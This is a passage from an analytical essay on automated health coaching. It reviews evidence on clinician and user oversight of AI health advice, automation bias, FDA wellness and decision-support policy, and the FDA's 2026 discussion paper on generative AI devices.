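One remedy is to give people a way to check. The University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) describes a six-month trial in which 72 people with type 1 diabetes, all using automated insulin delivery, could test treatment decisions on a "digital twin", a simulation of their own glucose and insulin, before making them. Showing the step count would be enough to let people check a walking prompt.

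The objections to lighter standards are strongest where the user can't check the advice and a mistake can quickly cause harm. Standards should depend on what the software advises, not on whether it is connected to a pump. The FDA already does this for insulin, with a separate class, described in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, for software that only recommends changes to insulin therapy. A general wellness coach can be asked for the same kind of advice, for example when a user with diabetes asks how much insulin to take before a run. Unless its maker has tested it for that use, the coach should decline to suggest a dose and refer the user to their prescriber.

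## Studies of clinician oversight and of what users understand

When an automated coach gives bad advice, a clinician checking its output might stop it, or the user might recognize it as wrong. Researchers have tested both safeguards, mostly outside coaching, and found that clinicians and users each miss many errors.

### Four forms of clinician oversight

A clinician can approve the software's rules before it sends anything, as prescribers did in the Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin. For a language-model coach, a clinician can approve topics and limits but can't read its sentences beforehand.

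A clinician can also approve each message, as doctors did with the dose changes in ADVICE4U. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice at K Health, an online clinic. Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests treatments, and a physician reviews every prescription before it goes out.

Clinicians can save time by reviewing only flagged cases. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. In the lightest form of oversight, a clinician is available if a case needs escalating. Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, can hand a conversation to a clinician within minutes.

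Some services combine these. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. Supervision can also be continuous. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic system, a few days before an urgent care visit, while a physician watched each conversation live. Live supervision is a sensible precaution in an early test with real patients, but it occupies a physician for the whole conversation.

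Suppose a coach sends one message a day to each of 10,000 users, and a clinician needs 30 seconds to check a message. Checking them all takes

$$10{,}000\times 30\ \text{s}=300{,}000\ \text{s}\approx 83\ \text{hours}$$

every day, which would keep 12 people busy for seven hours each. If the software flags 1% of the messages and clinicians check only those, they have 100 to read, which takes 50 minutes.

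| Form of oversight | Clinician time per day for 10,000 messages | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the rules beforehand | None, once the rules are set | Situations the rules didn't foresee |
| Approving each message | 83 hours | Errors the reader overlooks |
| Reviewing flagged cases | 50 minutes, if the software flags 1% | Errors the software doesn't flag, and flagged ones the reader overlooks |
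| Being available for escalation | Depends on how many cases are escalated | Problems that nobody raises |

A clinician could plausibly review a walking prompt in thirty seconds, but not advice that requires opening a patient's record. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft and about four and a half with one. At the faster speed, 10,000 messages would take about 740 hours.

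Drafts don't reliably save time either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth-led team analyzed more than 146,000 conversations and concluded that drafts can add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

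### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closest to testing oversight in which a clinician approves each message. It gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some with factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

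That figure reduces the benefit of having clinicians read every message. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of the 10,000 daily messages are harmful and the software's 100 flags include 40 of them. Clinicians who catch a third of the errors they read would stop about 13 harmful messages by reading only the flagged ones and about 17 by reading everything. Reading the unflagged messages would take another 82 hours and stop three or four more. But if the software flagged messages no better than chance, its 100 daily flags would include only one harmful message every two days on average.

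One reason clinicians miss errors is automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. One group's suggestions were sound, while the other's contained errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

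In the trial, physicians given sound AI suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with flawed suggestions was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. A working product would make errors in far fewer than half of cases, though reviewers might be less alert if errors were rarer.

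*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

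Accuracy cues can help clinicians check AI suggestions more carefully. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

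The gain is encouraging, but the physicians got both aids at once, so the trial can't show which one worked. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other language models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would all make.

In a closed loop, a wrong classification can also produce data that seem to confirm it. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an AI system wrongly classed some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Most did so regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. A clinician could make the same mistake when reviewing a coach that has wrongly labelled someone a "morning responder". The coach would send more morning prompts, so the clinician would see more walks after them, including walks the person would have taken anyway.

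*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a trial in real clinics. The researchers trained a classifier to tell, from physicians' notes, whether the physician had received a chatbot's report on the patient. The classifier did little better than guessing, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly between physicians who had received reports and those who hadn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply copy the reports, which seems too strong. The notes would also look alike if the reports mostly matched what physicians would have concluded on their own, in which case the trial wouldn't show what happens when a report is wrong.

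Clinicians also err by ignoring good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Scepticism alone is not enough for oversight, because rejecting every message would block the useful ones as well as the harmful ones.

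### Google's test of physician oversight

Vedadi and colleagues tested a full three-step workflow for approving an AI system's advice, using a version of AMIE called g-AMIE.

1. g-AMIE interviewed the patient by text. A second software agent checked every reply and removed any individual medical advice.
2. g-AMIE wrote a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.
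3. A primary care physician read the note beside the full transcript, edited whatever seemed wrong, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the interviews and wrote the notes under the same rules as g-AMIE. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether a person or g-AMIE had written a note. Independent physicians then rated the results.

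g-AMIE's work was better than that of either human group. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Overseeing it took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, although that comparison uses consultation times from an earlier study. The overseers found the reviewing demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

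The overseers' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. In 26 cases, the raters judged that the overseer hadn't edited the message to the patient appropriately. Edits generally improved the human groups' diagnoses. Regression to the mean may explain part of this difference, since a good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one.

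The physicians were still useful, because they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and the rating scales captured these corrections poorly. Some of their edits served purposes such as billing, which the raters may not have had in mind. The physicians also had no training in the task. Even so, the results show that a physician's approval is weak evidence that a message is right.

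The study concerned diagnosis, so its numbers don't transfer to coaching. A diagnostic overseer reads one long case and makes one consequential decision, while an automated coach's overseer would see thousands of short messages, most of them low-stakes. A coach also records what users do after each message, which gives its overseer feedback that g-AMIE's physicians never had. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, and a better model would probably leave overseers less to improve. The general lessons about long notes, tiring reviews and edits that don't always help are more likely to apply to coaching.

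The study's definition of individual medical advice would be hard to apply to a coach. It includes suggesting a lifestyle change tailored to the patient's needs and goals, which is the main work of a personalized coach. Under that rule, a coach could ask questions but would need a physician's approval for nearly every suggestion. The boundary is also unclear to people, since three raters who labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations for medical advice agreed 80% of the time.

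### Alerts, and the cases nobody flags

Clinics already routinely review flagged cases among patients whose devices send them readings. In the home blood-pressure programme in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, 174 users took 30,184 readings in a year, which set off 17,293 alerts. Software dealt with most of them, and staff handled 3,646 by hand, about one for every ten days that a user was active. At the same rate, 10,000 users would give staff about 1,000 alerts a day, ten times the load in the 1% example.

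Continuous monitoring produces more alerts. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, filters cut the median number from 74 per patient per day to 5. If the average were also five, 10,000 patients would still set off 50,000 alerts a day. The researchers say the study can't show whether the filters kept the alerts that signalled real deterioration.

Staff who get too many alerts stop responding to them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some nurses ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some staff switched them off.

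Better filters reduce the number of alerts clinicians have to review, though before-and-after figures can exaggerate by how much. According to *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, clinicians following 445 patients with implanted heart recorders reviewed 4,261 alerts before an AI filter was switched on and 2,509 afterwards, a drop of 1,752, or 41%. But the filter suppressed only 1,007 alerts, or 29% of those that would otherwise have reached staff, so the other 745 fewer alerts had some other cause.

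A maker can find out what a filter misses only by checking cases it didn't flag. Sane, Jäntti and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring*. A clinic at Helsinki University Hospital switched off every alert it considered clinically irrelevant for patients with implanted heart devices. For patients who had died, it then reviewed their last alerts and any changes to their alert settings.

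A coach's maker could have clinicians read 100 randomly chosen unflagged messages a day, which would take another 50 minutes. If they found nothing harmful in a month's 3,000 messages, the rule of three would put the harmful share below 0.1%, so there could still be up to about 10 harmful messages a day among 9,900 unflagged ones. If the clinicians missed two thirds of errors, there could be up to about 30 a day.

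Consumer devices also create work for doctors who never agreed to oversee them. *From wrist to heart* reports that more than half of people notified of an irregular pulse in the Apple Heart Study contacted a healthcare provider. At the Mayo Clinic, most patients who came in after such an alert had diagnostic tests, but only a minority turned out to have a heart problem that needed action. False alerts were also linked to users feeling physically less well.

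### Whether users notice wrong advice

Clinicians usually don't read the messages that consumer coaches send, so the user is often the only check on them. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people in Europe and Canada to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice on common health problems, five of which were wrong. The table shows how they judged the wrong ones.

| Wrong advice about | Judged it inaccurate | Neutral | Judged it accurate |
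|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |

On average, 58% of participants recognized a piece of wrong advice and 23% believed it. Participants rejected sound advice 14% of the time. They recognized wrong advice well for heartburn, which most adults know something about, but poorly for chest pain, where a mistake can be fatal. Participants who rated their health literacy highly did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others did.

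The study was small and exploratory. The two researchers decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's review, and all participants saw the scenarios in the same order. The study may also overestimate how well users judge advice from a watch, because asking people whether advice is accurate makes them more cautious, and they aren't asked that in everyday use.

People can still get wrong answers when they use accurate software. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) cites an Oxford study published in February 2026, in which chatbots identified medical conditions nearly 95% of the time when tested on clinical cases. Everyday users working with the chatbots got the right answer less than 35% of the time, a gap that testing the model alone would have missed.

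### Labels, explanations and stated uncertainty

It isn't clear that telling people advice comes from AI makes them more careful. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which people often trusted medical recommendations from AI more than those from human clinicians, even when the AI was wrong. But participants in the Sweetch trial still valued human coaches, and Denecke and Gabarron's respondents wrote that they trusted health professionals.

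The wording of the label may matter too. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared the credibility of an "AI nurse" and of ChatGPT, each with that of a human nurse. But a change in credibility is useful only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. Suppose that 95 of 100 messages are sound, and that a label cuts the share of messages people follow from 80% to 60%, for sound and unsound messages alike. The label then stops people from following 19 good messages and one bad one.

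Many experiments measure trust instead of judgment, but someone can trust AI in general and still not rely on a particular false claim. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* randomly assigned people to read correct or incorrect health text, with or without bold highlighting, and asked how much they trusted it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* is more careful because it measured general trust in AI text separately from reliance on the claims in a misleading article. It tested reliance with questions that required readers to draw inferences.

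Generic warnings seem to do little. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Cautious wording made little difference, because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident with or without it. The disclaimers varied in wording, and the researchers did not vary disclaimers, tone and accuracy independently, so the survey can't separate their effects.

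Specific information about error has done better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students played clinicians and classified tissue samples with an AI's help. The researchers told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was correct 80% of the time, and the rest nothing. Participants warned about errors took on less of the AI's bias. The traffic-light trial with physicians went further by rating each case, so physicians could see where to be careful.

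However, a rating of this kind helps users only if it is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. In the Mount Sinai triage test, ChatGPT Health stated almost the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so displaying it would have done little to help users tell them apart.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. This suggests that an explanation helps mainly when it contains something the reader can verify. Users can easily compare a step count with their own memory, but "Your recovery profile suggests that light movement would be beneficial" gives them nothing to check, even though it sounds more informative.

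These experiments used diagnoses, health articles and classification tasks, so applying their findings to coaching prompts is a guess, though one that researchers could test cheaply. A walking app could randomly add the step count to half its prompts, as HeartSteps randomized the prompts themselves. The step count would be helping if people responded to well-timed prompts as before but dismissed mistaken ones faster, such as a prompt to get moving sent to someone who is lifting weights. More walking alone would not show this, and a survey asking whether users felt well informed could show a large gain even if they responded to both kinds of prompt as before.

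### What it takes to contest a message

Suppose a coach writes, "You slept badly, so take a rest day." To contest this, the user needs to see the data behind it, such as "4 hours 50 minutes recorded, no data from 1 to 3 a.m." Someone who remembers taking the watch off at one o'clock can then see the mistake. The user also needs a way to correct it, such as a button marked "I slept fine" that removes that night from the data. Otherwise the software may record that the user ignored good advice and adjust its later messages accordingly.

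A clinician contesting the same message has no memory of the night, so needs the full log behind it, including what happened after earlier messages of the same kind. Vedadi and colleagues describe a case that shows why a summary isn't enough. The note g-AMIE wrote left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could notice the omission only by reading the transcript, which the review screen displayed beside the note.

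Clinicians also need the authority and the means to act. The overseers in that study could only send the message or ask for a follow-up, and several wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. Staff who monitor implanted heart devices in Australia told interviewers for *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation* that manufacturers' restrictions kept them from changing alert settings, and that this added to their workload. A clinician who can see that a coach's step goal is too high for a patient with heart failure, but can't lower it, isn't really overseeing the coach, regardless of what the law requires the maker to disclose.

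### Apple's study of health AI use

In November 2026 Apple launched the Apple Health AI Usage Study, which is open to up to 200,000 people in the United States aged 21 or over. Participants put health questions to an app that answers with links to medical research. Apple built the app with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool many clinicians use. Participants can choose to share data such as resting heart rate, activity, sleep and lab results. The app is meant to detect certain worrying questions and suggest seeing a health professional, so it relies on the user to seek care. The study lasts a year, according to AppleInsider's *New Apple health study* (2026).

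The study is large enough to show in detail what people ask, which answers they find clear, and how this differs between groups. Even a condition that only 1% of participants had could still involve 2,000 people. The study could also show whether people feel better prepared for medical appointments. According to ABC News, participants can rate the answers and will complete occasional surveys.

Ratings and surveys mostly record whether people feel informed. To learn whether people make better decisions, Apple would have to test them, for example by asking what they would do next and comparing their answers with a clinician's. Apple didn't mention a comparison group in its announcement, and without one the study can't show that the app improved anyone's decisions or health. A comparison between people who share their data and people who don't would not be enough, because those who share are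 probably already more interested in tracking their health. The participants will also all own an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, so they may understand the app's answers better than the average American.

The app answers people's questions, whereas a closed-loop coach starts the conversation and adjusts to the response. A person who has typed a question about chest pain is already paying attention to the answer, so the study won't show how carefully the same person reads a nudge that arrives during dinner.

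## What regulators and health-technology assessors require

Neither clinicians nor users reliably catch bad advice from an automated coach, so it matters what its maker has to prove before selling it. Regulators decide whether a product may go on sale, and health-technology assessors advise health services on whether it is worth paying for. Both ask for more evidence when the maker claims more, even if the software is the same.

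### How the claim sets the evidence

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. In 2016 Congress removed from that definition any software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease. The FDA policy *General Wellness* (2026), reissued on 6 January, covers products that fall just outside the exemption, for instance because they mention a disease. If a product is low-risk and makes only wellness claims, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device. Its maker then skips premarket review and the device rules on labelling, manufacturing quality and injury reports.

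One walking coach could therefore face very different demands.

| What the maker claims | US status | What the FDA expects before sale |
|---|---|---|
| It helps you walk more | Not a device | Nothing |
| Walking may help you live well with type 2 diabetes | General wellness product | General acceptance that walking helps, but no study of the coach |
| It shows your blood pressure as part of your recovery data | General wellness product, if it meets extra conditions | Validated readings, with no FDA review |
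| It treats type 2 diabetes | Medical device | FDA review, usually with clinical data |

The diabetes claim in the wellness category rests on plentiful evidence about walking, so a maker can make the claim whether its coach's prompts add 35 steps or none. The FDA notes that falling under the wellness policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. The Federal Trade Commission can still pursue false advertising, but usually only after the product is on sale.

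The policy's test of low risk is also narrow. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure someone without specific controls, but the test does not cover bad advice. The policy excludes apps that claim to treat anorexia, but an app whose maker claims only to help with weight management can stay within it even if the app congratulates someone with anorexia on losing more weight.

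### The WHOOP dispute over blood pressure

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness band maker, about Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness tool. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the FDA at the time considered blood pressure products to be medical devices because blood pressure is inherently associated with conditions such as hypertension.

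Both sides had a reasonable argument. A person who sees 150 over 95 on their phone will probably think of hypertension whatever the label claims, and a falsely low reading could lead someone to delay treatment. But heart rate is also linked to disease, and watches have displayed it for years without FDA review.

Six months later the FDA changed its position. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the January 2026 policy as a step back from the warning letter. A wearable that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability can now count as a wellness product if it meets six conditions:

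- It is non-invasive and not implanted.
- It uses no technology that would be risky without specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
- It is not meant to replace a device that the FDA has authorized.
- Nothing it claims, does or displays prompts a specific clinical action.
- It shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless its maker has validated them.

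One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the WHOOP band. It is a wrist-worn product for assessing activity and recovery that reports sleep and uses light to measure pulse rate and blood pressure. The FDA considers it a low-risk wellness product if the blood pressure values are validated, and a medical device if any claim implies medical use. A similar feature could therefore stay on sale today if it met both conditions for a wellness product.

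The FDA left accuracy largely to the makers. Validation can consist of the company's own testing, and the policy sets no limit on error, requires no minimum number of participants and does not oblige the company to publish its results, so neither wearers nor the FDA necessarily know how large a device's errors are. Glucose sensors that feed insulin pumps, by contrast, must meet the numerical limits described earlier. Suppose a wristband's blood pressure errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. A wearer whose true systolic pressure is 150 would see a reading below 140, a common threshold for hypertension, about 16% of the time.

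The policy also limits what the band can tell its wearer. If the estimate is 185 over 115 three mornings in a row, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful. It cannot name hypertension, call the reading abnormal, cite a clinical threshold or provide ongoing alerts to manage the condition. This keeps unreviewed products from diagnosing people, but someone with a dangerous reading gets a vague message. A maker that wants to send a clear message must have the product regulated as a device.

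Glucose wearables are harder to fit into the policy. Covington lists one among the products that can qualify if the maker warns people with diabetes not to use it. The FDA's example of a glucose wearable does not qualify because its microneedles pierce the skin, but a sensor that estimated glucose without piercing the skin could qualify.

The FDA's wellness policy is unclear about whether even a simple coach that reports sensed values may mention a disease. The policy allows wellness claims to do so in phrases such as "may help to reduce the risk of", but its discussion of sensed values lists references to specific diseases among the features that disqualify a product. A company whose watch estimates blood pressure and whose app adds that walking may reduce the risk of high blood pressure would be wise to ask the agency before making that claim.

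The rules for chatbots are even less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the 2026 update as only partly clarifying how sensor wearables and AI applications such as wellness chatbots are treated. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox News that the agency would not shut down a tool like ChatGPT over one inaccurate result. In remarks reprinted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), he said "we're not going to outrun that lion" and that the FDA would guard against major safety concerns.

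### Advice to clinicians and advice to patients

Software that advises clinicians has its own exemption. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, sets out four legal criteria, all of which software must meet to avoid being a device. It must not analyse medical images or patterns from sensors. It must work from medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as a lab result. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

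Closed-loop coaches will rarely qualify because they depend on continuous sensor data. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. Software that analyses a pattern for a medical purpose remains a device. A program that warned a cardiologist about a patient's falling step count would probably fail to qualify for the same reason.

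For software that could qualify, the FDA recommends that the maker disclose a good deal to the clinician:

- the intended users and patients
- the data the software needs, and of what quality
- how the algorithm works, in plain language
- the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including groups in which it is untested
- anything missing or unexpected in this patient's data

The FDA doesn't consider explanations from software enough when a decision is urgent, because the clinician won't have time to read them. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

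The 2026 version is looser than its predecessor in one respect. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that in 2022 the FDA clearly ruled out software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list. The agency now declines to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

None of this helps software that advises patients. The FDA holds that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers about a disease counts as a device, however well its reasoning is explained. In principle this is stricter than the rule for software that advises doctors, which is sensible because patients are less able to check the reasoning. In practice a consumer coach can avoid review by making only wellness claims, and the wellness policy doesn't require any explanation of the coach's advice.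 A doctor may therefore get validation data with a recommendation when a coach's user does not.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that generate text or other open-ended output. According to the page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It covers only products that are already medical devices, so most wellness coaches fall outside it. But its ideas would apply to any coach whose maker wanted to claim more than wellness benefits.

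The FDA's discussion paper would judge risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how severe the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples, including advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy (low risk) and advice on whether chest pain needs the emergency department (high risk). Three coaches might be placed on these axes as follows.

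| Coach | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that suggests short walks to healthy adults | Directs the user to act | Limited |
| A language model that answers a runner's question about chest pain | Directs the user to act | Severe |
| A voice assistant that tells patients their insulin dose under a prescriber's rules | Directs the user to act, within a clinician's limits | Severe |

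All three direct the user to act, so they differ mainly in the harm a wrong answer can do. The walking coach would also move up if its users had unstable heart disease. A product can also shift during a conversation, and the FDA is considering how to judge exchanges that start with general information and become instructions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive in the agency's view. This fits research suggesting that generic disclaimers change users' behaviour little.

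Open-ended software can receive any question, so no maker can test every case. The FDA suggests a "competency" approach, modelled on how medicine trains and credentials doctors. The maker would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on large sets of cases. According to Innolitics, these would cover ten areas, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's scope, and working equally well for different groups of people.

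Several of these tests target failures that outsiders have already found in consumer products, such as ChatGPT's inconsistent heart grades and ChatGPT Health's confidence in wrong answers. The FDA would also want graders independent of the product's maker and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. Google's SHARP evaluation, whose graders included Google employees and a Gemini model, would not meet that standard.

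After the benchmarks would come clinical confirmation, by one of five methods of increasing rigour:

1. running the software on past patients' data
2. shadow deployment, in which it works on live cases but nobody sees its output
3. conversations with actors playing patients
4. clinicians' judgments of real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study with a comparison group. But the easier methods, shadow deployment and testing on past data, suit a diagnostic tool better than a coach. In shadow deployment nobody receives the prompts, so they can't lead anyone to walk more, and the software has no responses to learn from. Past data also lack responses to messages that were never sent. To show benefit, a coach's maker would still need a prospective comparison.

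The paper's most contested question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards. The maker would rerun the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other software could do some of the monitoring.

Sampling catches common errors much better than rare ones. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful and clinicians review 500 a month. Each month's sample has about a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful message. If the reviewers miss two thirds of errors, as physicians did when checking drafted replies, the chance of catching one falls to about 15% a month, and it would typically take several months to catch the first. By then, a service sending a million messages a month would have sent users thousands of harmful ones.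 Monitoring can make up for limited premarket evidence only if the samples are large or the software is good at flagging likely errors.

### Physicians, industry and lawyers respond

RAPS's *GenAI*, from the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the docket had received more than 500 comments with competing views by the 19 October deadline.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. The providers have a strong case on testing, since a clinic can't inspect a model's training or run thousands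 of benchmark cases. But a clinic may be the first to see that an automated coach does badly with its own patients, so developers will need its reports. The paper doesn't settle how to divide monitoring duties.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging a device on the two axes of independence and consequences of error. It asks the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and deter investors. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours accepting less premarket study in exchange for more monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before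 launch. The first point is a real weakness of premarket studies, as Google's changes to its sleep tracking show. However, companies that build monitoring systems stand to gain from this exchange, and the first users bear some of the risk.

Lawyers question whether the FDA may regulate AI by testing its competency. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and concerns about confusion between regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA reviews products, so a competency test for software would bring a method from medical licensing into product review. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) treats as unresolved whether Congress would have to change the law, a question the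 FDA explicitly left out of its paper.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify whether a given function is a device, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. Formal guidance could be months or years away.

In the meantime the FDA decides case by case. In December 2025 it cleared a product from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. The design resembles that of Stanford's voice assistant for insulin. It is easier to review than an open-ended coach because the language model doesn't choose the treatment.

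### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device, which lets the maker carry out the planned changes without applying again. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. A coach updated every month would be hard to regulate if each update needed a new application. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

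For example, a plan could let a company retrain its detector of sitting whenever the new version keeps a specificity above 95% on recordings from 500 people, including slow walkers, whose data were not used to train it. If the new version fails, the company keeps the old one. The plan would not cover adding advice about insulin, because that would change what the product is for.

Software that learns from each user needs a different kind of plan. A bandit algorithm like the one in HeartSteps updates its probabilities every night, and nobody can list the new values in advance. The plan could instead specify the messages the algorithm may choose from, the lowest and highest probability of sending one, and the drop in performance at which learning stops.

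This arrangement is hard to apply to language models. A coach's behaviour can change when its maker rewrites the instructions or when an outside company updates the underlying model, perhaps without warning. Hall Render notes that such changes are hard to specify in advance. The FDA is asking how makers should detect them, and whether model developers could file confidential information with the agency for use in reviews of products built on their models. Filing would be voluntary, and the product's maker would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective. A coach sold as a wellness product does not need a change plan.

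### TEMPO and ACCESS

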